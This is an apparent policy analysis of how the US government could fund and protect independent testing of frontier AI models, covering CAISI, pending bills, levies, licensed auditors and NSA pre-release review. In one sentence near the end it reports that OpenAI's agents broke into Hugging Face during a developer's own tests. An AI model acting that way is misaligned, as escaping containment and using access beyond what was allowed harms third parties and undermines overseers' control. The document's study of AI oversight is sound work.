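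The US road death rate fell by 80% over six decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020), which credits new vehicle designs, automation and federal standards. Crash tests probably helped by showing which designs worked, but nobody can attribute the whole decline to them. The system also has weaknesses. At the time of the report, owners were still driving cars with unreplaced, potentially defective airbags, and NHTSA had been without a Senate-confirmed head since 2017.

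CAISI already does something similar when it downloads a Chinese model and tests it without asking the developer. A government could also buy access to closed models through ordinary accounts, without identifying itself, and test the model that customers use. But the developer could change that model the next day, whereas a car on the road stays mostly the same.

AI testers with only ordinary access would also lack much of what they need. A crash-test engineer can take a car apart, but a customer of a closed model cannot switch off its safeguards or read its raw chain of thought. Government crash tests also happen after a car goes on sale, when NHTSA can still order a recall. That delay is acceptable for a car with a weak door, since relatively few people will have bought one before the test, but much less so for a model that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack in the first week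 after its release.

Crash tests are also easier to interpret than AI evaluations. A dummy's sensors measure the force on its head and chest, and researchers can compare those forces with injuries in real accidents. They have plenty of data because thousands of people die on the roads each year. AI evaluators have no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check their results against.

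### Selecting the tester and paying the tester

People often treat selecting a tester and paying one as the same problem, but the two are separate in several of these industries.

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester? | Who pays? | Who can act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The Board, which can close the plant |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed rate | The Board |
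| Delegated aircraft certification | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer | The FAA, which can refuse a certificate |
| Drug review | The FDA | Drug companies and taxpayers | The FDA, which can refuse approval |
| Government crash tests | NHTSA | Taxpayers | NHTSA, which can order a recall |
| Outside AI evaluation in the US | Mostly the developer | The developer, or an evaluator's donors | Mostly the developer |

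Most of these arrangements use company money, including some that work fairly well. The money does the most damage when the company can also reward a lenient tester with more work. Funding a tester through donations, as METR does, removes only part of the pressure to be lenient, because the developer still chooses which testers to invite back.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business affects a tester's results. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that had ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront. A company could then no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still go to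 another agency the next time.

A good reputation might protect a tester's independence without any reform. If buyers and governments trust only strict evaluators, a developer gains little from hiring a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few testers. AI evaluation is such a market, and METR's critical reports have probably improved its reputation. But Duflo and colleagues also note that in recent American history, a few large, well-known audit firms did not keep financial reports reliable without government oversight.

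Assigning testers would have drawbacks too. An outsider needs time to learn a developer's systems, and one who was replaced every year would spend much of the year learning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where the learning takes a lot of work, as it does for financial auditors. An AI evaluator on a fixed term of two or three years would have time to understand the developer's monitoring, and the developer could not shorten the term after a critical report. Someone else would still need to repeat part of the evaluator's work, in case the evaluator grew too friendly with the developer's staff.

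## Ways to fund independent government testing

Most of the proposals in Congress would either give CAISI more money or require developers to hand over their models for testing, but not both. Four of the proposals deal directly with who tests frontier models for the US government.

| Proposal | Money for CAISI | Role of the developer | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Can volunteer its models | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
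| S. 3952, Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | No sum in the section on the center | Can volunteer its models | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $300 million over 2027–2029 | Must have a licensed auditor | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Mainly concerns another agency | Must give the government access before release | Introduced in the House on 10 November 2026 |

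The three introduced bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

### A law for the center

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) with four colleagues on 18 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, showed no further step as of August.

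The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), posted before the committee's vote, would establish the center in NIST. The Commerce Department would appoint its director, who would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI played only a marginal part in the June decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The bill would include the director in meetings on such decisions, but it could not ensure that officials followed the director's advice.

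The bill authorises $20 million a year, which is less than the $27 million the Trump administration requested for 2027. An authorisation provides no money, and Congress has funded CAISI since 2024 without one. A low figure could hold the budget down if appropriators treated it as a target.

The bill would let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000 in 2025 and far above the $195,200 in IFP's estimate. But $20 million would pay for about 57 specialists at IFP's cost per person, so most would still receive ordinary federal pay. Read literally, the limit of 15 could also apply to everyone the center hires under the bill, because the general hiring power is in the same subsection.

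Obernolte considers both the money and the limit on experts inadequate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered amendments to raise the funding to $100 million a year and remove the limit, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. FedScoop also reports that he withdrew the funding amendment. But two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a House rule stopped the amendments before he could formally introduce them, because the Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling.

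Roll Call's account is better evidence of what happened at the public meeting. The ceiling may explain why Obernolte gave up. It also fits a remark by Brian Babin, the committee's chair, who supported more money but did not want the sum to endanger the bill's progress. If the ceiling is real, supporters of a larger center have to persuade the appropriators as well as the Science Committee.

### What the two voluntary bills leave unchanged

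H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish, but developers could still decline to submit a model. The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. The center would need a company's consent to publish any information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local authority could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

These protections give developers a reason to share information. But a developer could block publication of a test score for its unreleased model by arguing that the score reveals information it supplied. The bill also doesn't stop an administration from removing a director after four days, as the White House did in April.

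Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It gives the center more work on guidance than on testing, and limits it to public or volunteered information. Two of its clauses could get in the way of independent tests:

- Only the company and the center could see material that the company calls confidential. Other agencies would get only aggregated information that does not identify the company, so the biologists and intelligence officers who now join CAISI's tests might have to leave the room.
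- The Commerce Secretary would have to prevent duplication with the work of the Energy Department's laboratories and of "relevant industries". A developer could say that repeating its own tests is duplication, although repeating them is how a government finds out whether they are right.

H.R. 9363 bars only "unnecessary" duplication, and only of NIST's other AI work. If Congress combines the two bills, that wording would protect independent testing better than the other bill's.

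### The end of this Congress and the start of the next

Supporters could still attach a CAISI law to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year and often uses to pass unrelated measures. The House version, for example, would extend a law on sharing cyber threat information through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July, a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed, 50–46, and work on a compromise was delayed until after the elections. In November, members pushed to add stricter controls on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nobody appears to have announced a CAISI provision.

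From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump can veto what passes. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because they want to protect their own committees' authority. A dispute over which committee is in charge could delay a CAISI bill even if most members want one.

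A larger appropriation would be simpler, because it needs no new statute. The Senate's draft for commerce, justice and science agencies totals $81.06 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. IFP's full $84 million would be about 0.1% of that. The money would let CAISI buy its own computing and hire more testers, so it would depend less on developers for both. CAISI would still need developers to give it access to their models, and Congress would have to approve the same sum again the next year.

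### Money that needs no new law

The administration could also fund CAISI from money it already has. NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of the agency's research account, according to IFP. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take $74 million, or about 9% of what NIST's laboratory programmes received in 2026.

Conditions that Congress attached to the 2026 money would make this difficult. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* explains that agencies need congressional approval to move money if doing so would cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5%. If NIST took just under 5% from every laboratory programme, it would free about $42 million, enough for IFP's limited center but not for the equipped one. Congress also gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, and appropriators may regard that as a ceiling.

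The researchers who lost the money would have good reason to object, since the House committee's bill would already cut their laboratories' budget. CAISI might also lose the help of the laboratories' biologists.

The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. It could pay for a secure testing facility or a first set of biology tests, but it is a poor fit for permanent salaries. Another loan from the Technology Modernization Fund looks unlikely to help much. MeriTalk reports that the House and Senate bills for 2027 would each give that fund $5 million in new money. CAISI borrowed twice that amount last time.

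Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. A government-run hospital system, for example, could pay to have a model tested before using it. Suppose an evaluation takes five specialists two weeks. Their time would cost about $67,000 at IFP's cost per specialist, and computing would add $140,000 at the equipped center's average, for a total of about $207,000. CAISI would have to sell more than 350 of these evaluations a year to raise $74 million, and it has publicly counted only a little more than 40 completed evaluations so far.

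Paid work would also change what CAISI tests. An agency that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it gives correct answers, and may not want to pay for a test of whether the same model can help someone build a weapon. Agencies could help more cheaply by lending CAISI their specialists, which IFP also suggests. These specialists would not come from the developers, but their agencies could recall them.

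None of these methods protects CAISI from political leaders, because the officials who move the money can move it back the next year.

### A foundation that could accept donations

The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could raise money from companies and philanthropists to support NIST's work. Members introduced the bill in the last Congress and again in this one. IFP wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and large partnerships, which are hard to run under federal spending rules. It expects appropriations to keep funding CAISI's core work.

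The foundation could bring specialists into government quickly. It could also let a developer pay for the fellowship of someone who will test its models. Even if the developer asked for nothing in return, a fellow who knew who was paying and hoped for another year of funding would have a reason to test those models less strictly.

Congress could bar donations from any company whose models CAISI tests, but this would exclude the richest likely donors. A tester can operate without company donations, as METR does. Congress could instead let these companies give only to a common pool, with no say over projects or people, and require every donation to be published. A ban is safer for fellowships in testing, but the pool might be enough for conferences or training courses.

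### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center for the Commerce Department. The government pays for such a center and sets its goals, while a university, company or non-profit runs it and hires the staff. Caltech, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

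The main advantage of a laboratory outside the civil service is that it could pay more than CAISI. The Federation says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The laboratory could also offer the freedom to publish research, which many industry scientists lack.

The Federation describes a small version, with dozens of researchers for a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full laboratory. It compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per person, covering all costs, which is barely half of IFP's figure for one CAISI specialist. A laboratory that spent $700,000 per person to compete with developers could employ only about 185 people on the same budget.

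Recent centers took about 18 months to set up. The MITRE Corporation's cybersecurity center for NIST, for example, took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. If the Commerce Department gave notice in January 2027, its laboratory might start in mid-2028, after several more generations of models had come out.

The laboratory would reduce the government's dependence on developers for staff and methods, but not for access. The department must also show that it knows enough to evaluate the laboratory's work, so it could not close CAISI and hand everything to a contractor. The Federation therefore wants CAISI to oversee the laboratory. This would avoid part of the FAA's mistake with Boeing, as long as the laboratory's higher salaries did not draw away CAISI's best engineers.

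### Charging developers

H.R. 9363 would leave the cost of testing with taxpayers. Congress could instead charge a levy to the companies that sell frontier models. Companies would owe the levy whether or not the government tested a particular model, and the amount would not depend on test results. The money would go into a common pool, from which CAISI would pay its own staff or the outside testers it assigned.

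The table shows how large the levy would have to be. Its revenue figures are unaudited, and everything else in it is arithmetic. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. Only six weeks earlier, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a rate of over $40 billion, so one of the figures may be wrong or the two may use different definitions. For Anthropic, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives the rate at the end of July.

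| Assumed yearly revenue of the two companies | Levy rate that raises $84 million | Cost per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $135 billion (OpenAI at $70 billion) | 0.062% | $0.62 |
| $105 billion (OpenAI at $40 billion) | 0.080% | $0.80 |
| $67.5 billion (half of the first figure) | 0.124% | $1.24 |

The last row assumes lower revenue because companies usually calculate such rates by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, which overstates a fast-growing company's revenue over a full year. Even then, the levy would take about an eighth of 1% of revenue.

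The companies could easily afford the levy, but it would make CAISI financially dependent on them. OpenAI would pay about $44 million and Anthropic about $40 million on the first row's figures, so each would provide around half of CAISI's money. If one of them lost half its revenue, or moved the relevant sales to another company, CAISI would have to raise the rate or cut staff. Officials might therefore worry about the finances of a company they were supposed to judge.

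Including Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in a levy would spread the cost, but Congress would have to decide what to base the levy on. A levy on total revenue would charge Google for its search advertising. A levy on AI revenue alone would require rules for products that mix AI with older services, and companies would have a reason to classify AI sales as something else. Congress could instead base the levy on the computing power used to train a model, which is harder to reclassify than revenue, though the government would need a way to check what developers report.

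A fee for each evaluation would be simpler. At 40 evaluations a year, $84 million comes to $2.1 million each, less than half what the FDA charges for a drug application with clinical data. But developers currently submit their models voluntarily, and a fee that size would encourage them to submit fewer. The fee makes more sense if the law requires the test. Either charge would also miss Chinese developers that publish their weights and sell little in the US, so taxpayers would still pay for tests of their models.

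An agency funded by fees from companies may come to serve those companies. The FDA's experience partly supports this concern, because drug companies negotiate the terms of their fees every five years. Congress could write CAISI's fee rate into permanent law, with no renewal and no negotiations over how CAISI does its tests. It could also require a minimum appropriation from taxes and let CAISI build a reserve equal to a year's budget. These measures would protect CAISI from one angry company, but they would not stop the industry from lobbying Congress to lower the rate.

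### Public computing

A common pool could also pay for outside evaluators' computing, so they would not need free credits from developers. An $84 million levy would be about 210 times the roughly $400,000 in computing that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI.

Congress could also provide computing power. The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource began as a pilot in 2024 and offers researchers shared computing, data and tools. The House Science Committee also approved that bill in June, 29–0, according to Roll Call. S. 3952 would let NIST use the Energy Department's supercomputers for AI tests, but NIST would normally have to reimburse the department, so an underfunded center would gain little.

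Public computing resources help mainly with testing open-weight models. For closed models, the government could give approved evaluators a cash allowance to buy ordinary access, so that they don't have to ask the developer for a favour.

### Licensed auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a larger plan in *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a draft dated 2 June. The draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay some experts more than the usual limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would also move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and it would license private organisations to audit frontier models.

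Every frontier company would need a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that the company would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI could presumably withdraw the licence of an auditor who did poor work. Licensing would go further than the White House accord, because companies would no longer decide for themselves who is qualified.

Licensing auditors does not determine who selects and pays them. In Gujarat, certified auditors still invented readings when the plants they audited chose them. The draft would work better if CAISI assigned the auditors and their fees came from a levy. CAISI would also need enough testers of its own to repeat part of each audit, which $100 million a year should cover.

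The draft has little chance in this Congress because it would also override many state AI laws. Democrats and civil society groups objected to that, while some Republicans feared the draft's regulations would hurt innovation. Congress could take up the auditing plan separately, but the plan might then lose the support of companies that mainly want one national set of rules.

### Compulsory access and the National Security Agency

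Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act a week after the elections. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how the bill would work. The Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department and the NSA to write rules for covered models. Before releasing a model or a substantially changed version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to test whether the model poses cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the testing by another 30 days.

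The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Of the proposals here, this one would do the most to reduce the government's dependence on developers' goodwill. Even the EU's AI Office has no comparable right to test models before release.

Under an exception in the bill, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the review on time. This would stop a slow agency from blocking a product forever, but an agency without enough testers would approve models by default. A team that spent 30 days on each review could complete only about 12 a year, and every substantial update would need a review too. Compulsory access would therefore make the shortage of money more dangerous unless Congress also increased funding.

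Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has the clearances and knows more about hacking than almost anyone. But it also collects software flaws for its own spying, so it may want to keep using flaws a model discovers that the public would want fixed. It has no tradition comparable to NIST's of publishing test results, and outsiders would find it even harder to learn how it reached a decision.

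Neither access nor money would prevent another accident inside a developer's own tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI to a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### Where the center should be

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in a successful American product. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether to make CAISI a separate agency within the department.

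The Energy Department is the strongest alternative because it has supercomputers, secure facilities and weapons scientists, all of which CAISI would otherwise have to borrow. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its own partners. The Defense Department understands military uses, but any test it ran on Anthropic's models would look like part of its dispute with the company. The State Department's diplomats could help with foreign agreements but could contribute little to the testing itself.

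NIST has a long record of publishing test results that companies accept, even companies ranked as low as 178th. Under its mission, it has few products to promote and no weapons to build. Moving CAISI out of NIST would also cause delays, since the center has already had three heads in four months and the conditions on the 2026 funding require congressional approval to relocate offices or staff. The Energy Department's laboratories could run the classified biology and nuclear tests for CAISI without the center moving, if CAISI had the budget to reimburse them.

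### Delay, leaks and political control

Developers say waiting for a government test would let foreign rivals catch up, and a month is a long time when leading companies release new models several times a year. But the White House's voluntary framework already provides for up to 30 days of access, and a developer can let the government test a nearly finished model while its own staff do their final checks. Congress could also set a shorter period for small updates, if the government, not the developer, decided which updates were small.

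Leaks are a serious risk, and government agencies have had some of the worst. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The government can reduce the risk by testing most models on the developers' own servers, so that it never holds those models' weights, but it would still hold test items and records of successful attacks. A law that gives CAISI more access should therefore also fund security staff, whose work is not measured by the number of evaluations finished.

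Political control is the hardest problem to solve with money. When officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June, neither more testers nor a levy would have helped the public, because the same officials would still have directed the center. A contractor's laboratory would be slightly more independent of them, but the government could still require it by contract to keep the results secret.

Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time. The director could withhold dangerous details or trade secrets, but would have to send them to the oversight committees with reasons for withholding them. NIST's face recognition programme shows that publishing is easier when the agency commits to it before anyone knows the results than when it decides case by case. H.R. 9363 already requires a yearly report on the center's budget and goals to two committees. That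 report could also list every model tested, including those whose results stayed secret.
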